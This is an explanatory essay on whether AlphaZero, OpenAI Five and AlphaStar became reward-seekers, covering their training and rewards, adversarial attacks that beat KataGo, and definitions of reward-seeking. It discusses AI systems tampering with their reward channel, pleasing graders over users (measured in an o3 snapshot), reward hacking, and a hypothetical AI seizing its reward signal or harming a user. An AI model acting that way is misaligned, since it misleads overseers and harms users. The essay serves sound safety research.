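# What AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar show about intense training and reward-seeking

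## The game-playing agents and the argument drawn from them

AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are programs that learned to play difficult games as well as top human players, or better. The AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI built them between 2017 and 2019. They used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number (the reward), and a training procedure adjusts the program so that it earns more reward next time. Because all three programs went through an enormous amount of this training, they have become test cases in an AI safety dispute over whether a system that trains hard enough for a reward will come to pursue the reward itself instead of the task the reward stood for.

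DeepMind's AlphaZero came first, in December 2017. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes one algorithm applied to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separate copy trained for each game. Each copy started with only the rules and played at random at first. In 100-game matches, the chess copy beat Stockfish, a conventional champion chess program, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. The shogi copy won 90 games and lost 8 against Elmo, that year's computer champion, and the Go copy beat an earlier DeepMind program 60 to 40.

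OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, an online game in which two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and each side sees only the part of the map near its own units. Five copies of one neural network controlled the five characters. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that on 13 April 2019 they beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI then opened the system to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, counting as wins the 3,140 that human players abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the 117 characters, so this was not quite the full game.

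AlphaStar, also from DeepMind, plays StarCraft II, in which each player builds an economy and an army and commands hundreds of units in real time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, entered it under anonymous accounts on the game's official matchmaking service. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three of the game's races and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. It first learned to imitate recorded human games, whereas AlphaZero started from random play. Imitation alone put it above 84% of players, and reinforcement learning then raised it to Grandmaster level.

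### Reinforcement learning in one move

Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) uses board games to explain the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is whatever it acts on, here the game. The policy is the trained function that maps the agent's observations to actions, usually by giving a probability for each available action. An episode is the unit of training over which reward is counted, usually one game. In chess or Go, the reward is commonly +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with no reward before the game ends. The update is the step that changes the policy based on the reward.

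Suppose an agent is playing noughts and crosses and only the middle row is still empty. The agent holds two opposite corners, so it wins at once by taking the centre. The opponent holds the other two corners, so if the agent plays left or right, the opponent takes the centre and wins. The agent's policy consists of three scores, one per square, all starting at zero. Each square's probability is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of those powers for all three squares, so each probability starts at one third. The agent picks a square at random with these probabilities, and the game ends with a reward r. The score of the square it played then changes by r × (1 − p), and the score of each other square changes by −r × p, where p is that square's probability before the update.

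| Square | Before | After playing centre (r = +1) | After playing left (r = −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 33% | 21% | 16% |
| Centre | 33% | 58% | 42% |
| Right | 33% | 21% | 42% |

One win in the centre makes the policy much more likely to play there. One loss on the left makes it less likely to play left and raises the probability of the other two moves equally, since the loss doesn't show which of them was better. After a few dozen episodes, the policy will play the centre nearly every time.

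The real agents use neural networks instead of the toy version's three scores (OpenAI Five's network has about 159 million adjustable numbers), and their update rules are more elaborate. AlphaZero's also depends on tree search, which chooses a move by simulating possible continuations and averaging their estimated values. But as in the toy version, the policy takes in observations of the game, while the reward goes to the update rule. Once training stops, there is no reward, so a finished chess program receives none for winning, as the forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* points out.

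The agents also needed opponents, and humans are too few and too slow, so they trained through self-play, in which an agent plays against current or earlier copies of itself. AlphaZero's latest network chose the moves for both sides. OpenAI Five played against its newest version in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%. Because the opponent improves whenever the agent does, winning doesn't become easy, and the agent can keep improving long after it has passed every human player. However, if version A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, training can cycle among them indefinitely without progress. To avoid this, Vinyals and colleagues trained AlphaStar in a league of many agents, some of which were there only to find weaknesses in the main ones.

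### The worry

People ordinarily say that the agent in the example is "trying to maximize reward". Plaat describes the agent's goal this way, as do most textbooks. If the description is literally true of a capable agent, it has an unpleasant consequence, because the agent may be able to increase its reward in ways other than doing the intended task.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealized agent that must learn from experience what its reward depends on. Its designers send a large reward when something about the world satisfies them. The agent can hypothesize either that the reward depends on the state of the world or that the sending of the reward was itself what satisfied the designers. No observation can refute the second hypothesis, and an agent that adopts it has a reason to interfere with the delivery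 of its reward.

*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a popular account of the same argument in The Conversation, uses the example of a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera pointed at the box passes the number to the agent as its reward. Past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number the camera sees. A sufficiently advanced agent could find out which of the two determines its reward by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens. If the reward follows the paper, the agent will then work to control what the camera sees and disregard the state of the world.

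The box, the camera and the wire between them make up a reward channel, the machinery that computes, stores and delivers the reward. A channel is exposed if the agent can alter it other than by doing the task, and the piece of paper shows that this one is exposed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2017) argued in conference slides that the problem is general, because the rewards in a real reinforcement learning problem come from the environment, and an agent might hijack the mechanism that generates them. A chess program in training also has a reward channel, the code that recognizes checkmate and passes +1 to the update rule, but no legal chess move edits that code.

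Reward-seeking, roughly, means choosing actions because of what the agent believes will be rewarded, even where this departs from the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, looked for it in language models, where a grader (a program, model or person that scores outputs) supplies the reward. The paper compared successive snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. On some coding and honesty tests, later snapshots more often chose what they believed the grader would reward over what users or developers wanted. So more reinforcement learning went together with more reward-seeking in at least one case, but apparently not in the game-playing agents.

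### The argument

The argument from the games has four premises.

1. The developers optimized the agents very hard.
2. The reward coincided with the task, so that earning more of it meant playing better.
3. The agents could affect the reward only by playing.
4. The agents did not become reward-seekers.

Premises 1 to 3 are about how the developers set up the training, and the section on training checks them against the developers' papers. Premise 2 is the least secure of the three, because OpenAI Five also received reward for things like collecting resources, and AlphaStar for following human strategies.

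Premise 4 is a different kind of claim, because observing the agents' play may not settle it. Nobody saw AlphaZero try to tamper with its scoring code, but that doesn't establish that it was not a reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues note that a model pursuing the grader's approval and a model pursuing the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Premise 2 puts the game-playing agents in that position. The better the reward matched the task, the less their play can show about which of the two they were pursuing. The section on the meaning of reward-seeking therefore covers whether a game-playing agent could have shown it at all. AlphaZero has its own section because its tree search picks moves by their predicted outcome, and the outcome is what the reward measures.

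People draw two conclusions from the four premises, and the two are easy to confuse. The narrow one is that intense training alone does not produce reward-seeking when the reward matches the task and the agent can't access its own scoring. The broad one is that intense training is harmless in general.

If the premises hold, the three agents are counterexamples to the claim that enough optimization always ends in reward-seeking, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. Generalizing from them to all agents in similar conditions requires an explanation of why training would not produce reward-seeking. Turner (2022) offers one in *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it, and that those need not include any thought about reward. Suppose an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around.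 Training that selects for reward then selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects, so selection gives no special advantage to an agent that cares about reward. Turner limits the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly from reward, a description that fits OpenAI Five and AlphaStar better than AlphaZero. The section on further training covers whether Turner's explanation would still hold if training on a single game went on much longer.

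The broad conclusion holds only if premises 2 and 3 could fail without changing the result, and Turner's critics dispute this. In a comment on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that for a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world, choosing whatever it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour reward-seeking. He also doubted that limited exploration would prevent this unless reward and task matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden added that small mismatches might be enough, because a system that learns from human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will get the highest rating. Chess has no such gap between winning and getting the point for a win. The section on games with faulty or reachable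 scoring covers what happened when one of the two conditions failed, and the section on language models covers what happened after hard training on many tasks with imperfect graders.

"Harmless" can mean free of reward-seeking or it can mean safe, and a system can be one without the other. According to *Chess bots do not have goals*, a chess program has no real-world goals and, however long it trains, won't seek out extra games or bait weak opponents into mistakes, because training never rewarded such things. The post also attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, and to many others the belief that with enough optimization even a chess bot should become dangerous. A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied that they had never heard anyone express that belief. They held that chess programs do pursue goals but are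 safe because they can output so little that one could list every possible move in advance and check that none of them hurts anybody.

*RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, an essay on the pessimistic side, gives a similar explanation for why game-playing programs do no damage: "they don't even know that the real world exists." An agent that could act outside the game would be alarming if its objective were to win at all costs, even though that objective concerns the task and involves no reward-seeking. The broad conclusion could therefore mean either that hard optimization doesn't make systems pursue reward or that it doesn't make them dangerous. Experiments on language models can test the first claim, while the second also depends on what the system is able to do.

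## How the three agents were trained, how hard, and for what reward

DeepMind and OpenAI published enough about the training of the three agents to check premises 1 to 3. Whether premise 1 holds depends on what "optimizing hard" means, because the obvious measures differ by large factors. Premise 2 holds for AlphaZero, but only approximately for OpenAI Five and AlphaStar.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned in a loop between a neural network and a tree search. The network takes in a board position and produces a probability p for each legal move and a number v between −1 and 1 that predicts the result of the game. The search uses p and v to run 800 simulations, and the number of times it visits each move gives a new and usually better set of probabilities, π. The program samples moves for both sides from π until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0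 for a draw and +1 for a win.

The training procedure takes positions from these games and adjusts the network to make the following quantity smaller:

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the predicted result. The term −πᵀ log p is smallest when the network's own move probabilities equal those the search found. The last term is a small penalty on the size of the network's adjustable numbers θ, which discourages memorizing the training data. The constant c sets the strength of that penalty.

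Suppose a position has three legal moves. The network gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the search gives them 70%, 20% and 10%. The network predicts a result of 0.2, and the player goes on to win, which counts as 1. The prediction part of the loss is then (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and the move part is 0.89. Raising the prediction to 0.3 would cut the prediction part to 0.49. Matching the search's probabilities exactly would cut the move part to 0.80, its minimum.

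The reward z appears only in the prediction part. AlphaZero's network learns which moves to choose by copying the search, which favours moves that lead to positions with a high v. The results of past games therefore affect the choice of moves only through v, whereas training directly made the noughts-and-crosses player of the previous section more likely to repeat the moves of games it won.

Silver and colleagues ran 700,000 of these adjustments for each game, each on a batch of 4,096 positions. They used 5,000 first-generation TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Training took nine hours and 44 million games for chess, 12 hours and 24 million for shogi, and 34 hours and 21 million for Go. The chess copy surpassed Stockfish after four hours, and the shogi copy surpassed Elmo in less than two. In the final match against Stockfish,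 AlphaZero won 25 games with White. With Black it won three and drew 47.

Silver and colleagues mention that two of DeepMind's earlier Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, ultimately trained for about 100 times as long as AlphaZero, and that the team did not try to repeat such a long run.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five's network chose actions directly, without search. OpenAI trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a method that also became common for training language models. In OpenAI's setup, PPO worked roughly as follows.

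1. The current policy plays about half a minute of Dota 2. The system records what the agent observed, what it did, how probable that action was, and what reward followed.
2. The network also has an output that predicts how much reward is still to come. The system compares this prediction with what actually happened, and the difference is called the advantage.
3. The update raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.
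4. A cap limits each change. Once an action's probability has risen 20% above what it was when the agent played it, say from 10% to 12%, PPO gives no credit for raising it further. The data came from the old policy and would be a poor guide to a very different one.
5. The machines fetch the new policy and carry on playing.

OpenAI Five needed fresh data to learn quickly. Although the project lasted months, Berner and colleagues found that a delay of a few minutes between play and update slowed learning significantly. Using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. OpenAI therefore produced new games very quickly, using between 80,000 and 172,800 processors, while up to 1,536 GPUs computed the updates. Each update was averaged over one to three million time steps of play.

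OpenAI Five trained for 180 days spread over ten months, and had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of compute by its match against OG. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the total is about 6.7 × 10²² operations. This figure includes only the GPUs that computed updates, which made up about 30% of the cost. Most of the rest went to playing the games.

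Over ten months of training, OpenAI's developers changed OpenAI Five's network, its inputs and the game version more than twenty times. Each time, they carried over the learned skill using a procedure they called surgery. They later trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final design. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, about a fifth of the original's total, and beat the original in over 98% of games. It was still improving when they stopped training it.

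In August 2018, two months into training, OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, the main Dota 2 championship. From October on, it won all its recorded matches against professional teams, including its two games against OG, which lasted 38 and 21 minutes. Against the public, it lost 42 of the 4,117 games that humans played to the end, or about 1%.

### AlphaStar

Learning StarCraft II from random play is very hard. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse when it first tries aircraft, because it handles them badly. Random experiments are also very unlikely to produce the thousands of steps needed to build aircraft and use them well. Vinyals and colleagues therefore first trained the network to predict each player's next action in 971,000 recorded games by people in the top 22% of players. They then refined it on 16,000 games won by much stronger players.

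They also extracted a summary of the player's strategy from each recording, listing the first 20 buildings and units and everything that appeared later. The network could take a summary as an extra input, so a single network learned to play many strategies on request.

Twelve agents then trained at once in the league by reinforcement learning, with an algorithm related to PPO. Three were main agents, one for each of the game's races. Three "main exploiters" played against the main agents to find their weaknesses, and six "league exploiters" searched for strategies that no player in the league could beat. The league regularly added frozen copies of the agents as opponents, and had almost 900 of them by the end. A main agent played 35% of its games in ordinary self-play and 50% against past players, most often those that gave it the most trouble. The remaining 15% were against opponents it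 had forgotten how to beat and against old exploiters.

Each AlphaStar agent trained on 32 third-generation TPUs for 44 days. Their ratings on the official matchmaking service were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 for the three races, compared with an average of 3,699 for the version trained only to imitate humans. AlphaStar won 61 of the 90 games in its final evaluation. That is a lower win rate than OpenAI Five's, but the service pairs players of similar strength.

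AlphaStar's strength depended heavily on the human recordings. In a smaller test, Vinyals and colleagues trained a version with no human data, and it reached a rating of 149. The game's built-in "very easy" opponent was rated 418, a version trained only by imitation 936, and the version with every use of human data 1,540. AlphaStar was optimized hard, but its training started from human play, and its rewards kept it tied to that play.

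### Did the developers optimize hard?

Compute is the usual measure of how hard an agent was trained. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) calculates it as the number of operations per frame of experience times the number of frames. This formula is for agents that don't plan, so it leaves out the operations an agent like AlphaZero uses for search. The developers also reported hardware differently for the three agents, so we can't compare their operation counts on equal terms, but we can compare how much play was used to update each agent.

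| | AlphaZero (chess) | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar (each agent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | 9 hours | 180 days | 44 days |
| Network updates | 700,000 | about 7 million | – |
| Moments of play used in updates | 2.9 billion | 7 to 22 trillion | about 190 billion |

These totals are calculated from the published batch sizes and speeds. The total for OpenAI Five is a range because its batch size changed during training. By this count, OpenAI Five trained thousands of times harder than AlphaZero, but most of the difference disappears if we count AlphaZero's simulations. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move, so at about 80 moves a game, its 44 million chess games involved nearly three trillion simulations.

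These compute totals are only loosely related to how far each policy moved towards higher reward. Rerun used a fifth of OpenAI Five's compute and played much better, so a large part of the original's 6.7 × 10²² operations went into relearning and false starts.

The agents' training can be compared with reinforcement learning on language models. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, took 100,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The research organization Epoch AI puts the chip's peak at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and assumes that reinforcement learning achieves 5% to 20% of it. That gives a total of 1.8 to 7.1 × 10²² operations. OpenAI Five's total is near the top of that range, even excluding the machines that played its games. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used somewhat more,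 roughly 10²³ operations, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, though that figure may include other kinds of training.

The leading companies have probably gone well beyond this. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports that public data on this kind of scaling is thin and that efficiency has likely improved since o1 and o3. So the game agents of 2019 had about as much reinforcement learning as the documented language models of 2025, and likely much less than the largest models of 2026. But all of their training was on a single game, while a language model's training is spread across many kinds of problem.

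### How far from perfect play

One could also measure intensity by how close the agent came to the highest reward available. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a perfect player is one that no opponent can exploit. An agent's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent would win against it than against a perfect player. Nobody can compute this for a game as large as Go, but training an opponent that reliably beats the agent shows that its exploitability is not small.

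Some public teams beat OpenAI Five more than once, and Rerun beat it nearly every time. Vinyals and colleagues point out that AlphaStar's anonymous matches do not directly measure how well an opponent could exploit it by playing it repeatedly.

In *Approximate exploitability* (2020), Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent to beat a replica of AlphaZero at Go. The opponent won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica ran 800 simulations a move.

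In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could query KataGo's network to predict the replies. An early version, trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo, won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points.

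Wang and colleagues then blocked that trick with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, because KataGo failed to detect the danger in time. The adversary won 95.7% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations a move, enough to make KataGo far stronger than the best humans, and 72% when KataGo ran ten million. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to amateurs, but human experts have learned its method and can use it to beat KataGo unaided.

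KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own. One was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender. The other was a new Go program that used a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network. All three defences stopped or greatly weakened old attacks, but new attacks still beat them.

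| Defence | Simulations per move by the defender | Win rate of a new adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added ring positions, late 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Added ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender won only 4% when the defender ran 4,096 simulations, and it took a different adversary, with much more training, to reach 42% at the highest setting. Still, all but one of the attacks in the table used a variant of the ring, which a human beginner can learn to defend against after one explanation.

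Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since an agent that only plays an equal opponent has little incentive to explore strange positions. Consistent with this, *Scaling laws and Zipf's law in AlphaZero* reports that AlphaZero agents learn the most frequent board positions first. They would learn very late, if at all, about a ring that almost never occurs in self-play.

Premise 1 is therefore true if it means that the developers used a great deal of compute and got agents far stronger than most or all humans, but not if it means that the agents came close to the maximum reward. Someone who expects reward-seeking only near that maximum can fairly reply that none of these agents was near it. But that can't fully explain why the agents seem not to have sought reward, because Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking in a version of o3 that was not close to perfect at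 its tasks either.

### What the rewards paid for

AlphaZero's reward was only the result of the game, weighted equally for every move, with two small qualifications. Silver and colleagues cut off chess and shogi games that ran too long and counted them as draws, so a player in a lost position could in principle have gained by stalling. They also scored Go by the Tromp-Taylor rules, a convention for computers under which stones stay on the board until a player captures them, whereas human players agree at the end to remove stones that can't be saved.

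The opponent that Timbers and colleagues trained exploited this difference, and human scorers would have given those games to AlphaZero. KataGo's habit of passing too early is a similar case. KataGo had trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, so it lost reward by passing early. The reward fit the task, but KataGo had failed to learn what it rewarded.

AlphaStar's main reward was also −1, 0 or +1 for the result. To reflect the true goal of winning, Vinyals and colleagues left it undiscounted, so a win counted in full however far off it was. In some training games, they also gave the agent a strategy summary from a human recording and extra reward for building the same things in a similar order. Each type of extra reward was switched on 25% of the time. Throughout training, they penalized the agent when its action probabilities moved away from those of the version that had imitated humans.

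Both additions could conflict with winning, since the best move may be one that no human would make. The full training signal therefore did not match the task exactly, although the win reward did. The additions were meant to keep the agent trying a wide range of strategies, and they made it stronger in the smaller test. Adding the penalty raised its rating from 1,020 to 1,400, and adding the strategy summaries raised it to 1,540. In the matches against humans, AlphaStar played without a summary and was free to choose its own strategy.

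Of the three rewards, OpenAI Five's differed most from the plain result of the game. Berner and colleagues wrote it at the start of the project from their own knowledge of Dota 2 and changed it little afterwards. These are some of its main terms.

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Whole team |
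| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | One character |
| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | One character |
| Dying | −1 | One character |
| Killing an enemy character | −0.6 | One character |

A kill brings a lot of gold and experience, so the developers gave the kill itself a negative reward to bring the total down to a sensible level.

OpenAI then adjusted these rewards in three ways. First, it multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because characters become so powerful late in the game that late rewards would otherwise have far outweighed earlier ones. Destroying a barracks after 30 minutes earned about 1.3 instead of 6. Second, a setting called team spirit (τ) determined how much teammates shared their rewards. A character that earned ρ received (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄, where ρ̄ is the team average. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training,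 so that the characters first learned to look after themselves and later shared everything equally. Finally, it subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each character's reward, so that neither team could gain unless the other lost.

Suppose one character collects 100 gold ten minutes into the game while nobody else earns anything, and τ is 0.5. The gold is worth 0.6, which shrinks to 0.36 by that point in the game. The team average is 0.072, so the character receives 0.216 and each teammate 0.036. Each enemy loses 0.072, so the gains and losses add up to zero.

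OpenAI also discounted future reward. With the longest time horizon, 14 minutes, a reward 45 minutes away counted for only about 4% of its value. At the start of a full-length game, the win reward of 5 was worth about 0.2, and one character could earn the same amount by collecting around 170 gold with rewards fully shared. So early in a game, the agent's training depended almost entirely on the intermediate events.

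Designers can add extra rewards without changing which policy is best if each one equals the change in some score of the game state, because the extra rewards then cancel out over a whole game. Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on this idea but note that its guarantees don't apply. For example, the agent kept the reward for gold even if it later lost the gold.

### Did the shaping distort play?

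OpenAI's shaped reward visibly affected how its agent played in a few ways. At one stage the five characters tended to stay together on one of the map's three main paths and fight any opponents who came there. Berner and colleagues describe this as a trap that raised reward in the short term but lowered it in the long term, because the team gave up the resources on the other two paths. They added another reward term, a penalty of 0.15 for each second a character spent outside its assigned path, but a later test suggested that it had made little difference. They also say that the reward probably influenced the agent's general style, which relied heavily on large group battles.

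While looking into a failed surgery, a member of the team found by accident that setting 128 of the network's numbers to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unmodified version. The shaped reward stayed about the same, and Berner and colleagues believe this is why training had never found the improvement. The two policies earned nearly equal reward but were not equally good at winning, which premise 2 rules out. However, the gap was small, and nobody worked out why zero was special.

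The reward could, in principle, have caused a worse problem, with a team that was far ahead putting off winning to collect more gold and destroy more buildings. OpenAI Five showed no obvious sign of this against OG, and won the second game in 21 minutes. This doesn't prove that the agent cared about winning above all, because intermediate rewards shrank and future rewards were discounted, both of which made delay less attractive. But it suggests that the shaped reward and the task rarely conflicted seriously.

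In a small experiment, OpenAI also tried a reward based only on winning or losing. The agent learned more slowly and played the early game less well, but it comfortably surpassed a hand-written program that can defeat human beginners. So the shaping mainly saved time. With a much longer run, OpenAI might have trained a version of OpenAI Five that satisfied premise 2 as well as AlphaZero does.

Premise 3 holds for all three agents. AlphaZero's chess network could express 4,672 moves, and the program set the probability of illegal ones to zero. OpenAI Five had up to 1.8 million combinations of action and target, and AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible actions. All of these were commands within the game, such as moving a unit, casting a spell or shifting the camera. None gave the agents access to the code that computed the reward. Unless the game itself had a bug, they could get more reward only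 by playing in ways that earned it.

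## What reward-seeking means and whether a game player could show it

Premise 4 is that the game-playing agents did not become reward-seekers. AI safety researchers have defined reward-seeking, or something very close to it, in at least three ways. The premise is almost automatically true under two of these definitions, because the agents had no information about their own training. Under the third, it is a claim about what the agents would choose in a situation they never faced.

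### Three definitions

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" only by what it chooses. Such an agent gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, it would take the reward and skip the pizza. Turner adds that the agent need not represent reward explicitly or search for ways to get it.

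In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets stricter conditions for a "reward-on-the-episode seeker". It must understand the process that trains it (situational awareness) and aim to do well by some part of that process, such as the rating a grader gives or the number the computer stores. It must also want this for its own sake. Carlsmith compares it to an engineer who cares about good performance reviews and not about making good widgets. An engineer who wants good reviews only to get a raise belongs to a separate category. "On the episode" means that it seeks reward only within the current episode, so a chess player of this kind would not lose today's game to weaken the copy of itself it meets tomorrow.

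For OpenAI Five, it isn't clear what the reward on the episode would be. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from an AI safety organization, points out that the phrase is ill-defined when reward arrives at many points in an episode. What strengthens or weakens an action at time t is its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

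Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. OpenAI Five got rewards for gold and towers throughout the game, so each action had a different return, and an agent could in principle seek only the return on its current action. AlphaStar's undiscounted reward for winning gave every action in a game the same return, so the two targets were the same for AlphaStar.

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the extent to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. They measure it by changing those beliefs and checking whether the behaviour changes. The definition applies whatever the model's ultimate motive is. It also covers seeking approval outside training, for example from a monitor that watches a deployed model. A model can be a reward-seeker on coding tasks without being one in conversation.

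The definitions give different verdicts on some imaginable agents.

| Agent | Turner | Carlsmith | Højmark and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has no idea what reward is, but stumbled on a way to tamper with its score and now does so reliably | Yes | No | No |
| Pleases its grader during training, but only to gain power later | Probably | No | Yes |
| Tailors its answers to a monitor after release, when no reward is at stake | No | No | Yes |

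*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) lists everything AlphaZero's network could observe. Its input was 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers. These gave the positions of the pieces over the last eight half-moves, whether a position had repeated, whose turn it was, who could still castle, and two move counters. The input contained nothing about rewards, earlier games or training, and the network had no memory from one game to the next. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar also observed only the game they were playing.

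None of the three agents had the situational awareness that Carlsmith requires, and none had beliefs about a grader that an experimenter could change. Premise 4 is therefore true on both definitions, but it would also be true of a pocket calculator. On Turner's definition, whether AlphaZero sought reward depends on what it would do if it had to choose between winning and getting the reward. According to premise 3, it never had that choice.

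### High reward, reward hacking and reward-seeking

A high reward is not in itself a sign of reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, a forum post that models mathematically when training might produce reward-seeking, gives the extreme example of a policy that memorizes a table of the right action for every situation in training. This policy would earn the maximum reward without representing reward at all.

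Reward hacking is also different from reward-seeking. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defines it in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* as getting high reward through strategies that whoever set up the reward did not want. He was objecting to people who used the term for o3's lying and cheating in everyday use, when there is no reward to hack. An agent can meet his definition whatever its motive. A well-known example is an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that went round in circles hitting targets for points and never finished the race. Højmark and colleagues exclude it from reward-seeking because the agent was not aware of its situation. Conversely, a reward-seeker never hacks its reward if its grader makes no mistakes and it cannot tamper with the reward channel, because doing the task is then the only way to get the reward.

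Even a visible conflict between the reward and the task would not have shown whether OpenAI Five was a reward-seeker or had only learned to pursue the things that were rewarded. If its shaped reward had led it to delay winning to collect more gold, that would have been reward hacking, and it would have looked like an agent that cares about its score. But an agent that had learned to pursue gold, with no notion of a score, would have done the same. Carlsmith uses the term "training saint" for an agent that pursues whatever the training process rewards but takes no interest in the process. In OpenAI Five's case, such an agent would pursue gold, towers and the other items in its shaped reward.

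### Planning, and where the agent places the reward

*Physics of RL* contrasts taking actions that happen to lead to high reward with thinking about the grading process and optimizing for it. In the comments, Byrnes objected that this mixes up whether the agent plans ahead with whether it treats the reward process as fixed from outside or as a part of the world that it can change. The answers to these two questions are independent, so there are four combinations.

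Byrnes illustrated them with an AI that is supposed to improve its user's health and gets reward based on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count.

| | Treats the reward process as fixed | Treats the reward process as part of the world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plans ahead | Works out a plan to force the user to exercise forever | Works out a plan to seize its own reward signal and set it to infinity |
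| Does not plan ahead | Happens to pressure the user a little, gets more reward, and does it more and more | Happens to alter its own reward a little, gets more reward, and does it more and more |

The agents in the left column are no safer than those in the right. In Byrnes's version, the planner on the left also injects the user with drugs and kills anyone who might rescue the user. The definitions above give different answers for the agent at the bottom right. Turner would count it as a reward optimizer, although it never thinks about reward.

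AlphaZero belongs at the top left. It plans ahead by tree search, and the rules of chess determine the result of every game it simulates. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar chose their actions without a search, which suggests they belong at the bottom left.

The row for OpenAI Five and AlphaStar is uncertain, though, because a network can learn to plan without a built-in search. The Kempner Institute's *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* reports that recurrent agents, whose networks carry a memory from one moment to the next, developed implicit planning in a foraging task. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar also had recurrent networks and played games that reward foresight, so they may well have planned internally to some extent.

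The column is a bigger problem for the argument. An agent that can't influence its reward process will act as though the process is fixed, regardless of how the agent works internally. Placing the three agents in the left column therefore only restates premise 3 and gives no independent support to premise 4.

### What winning play can reveal

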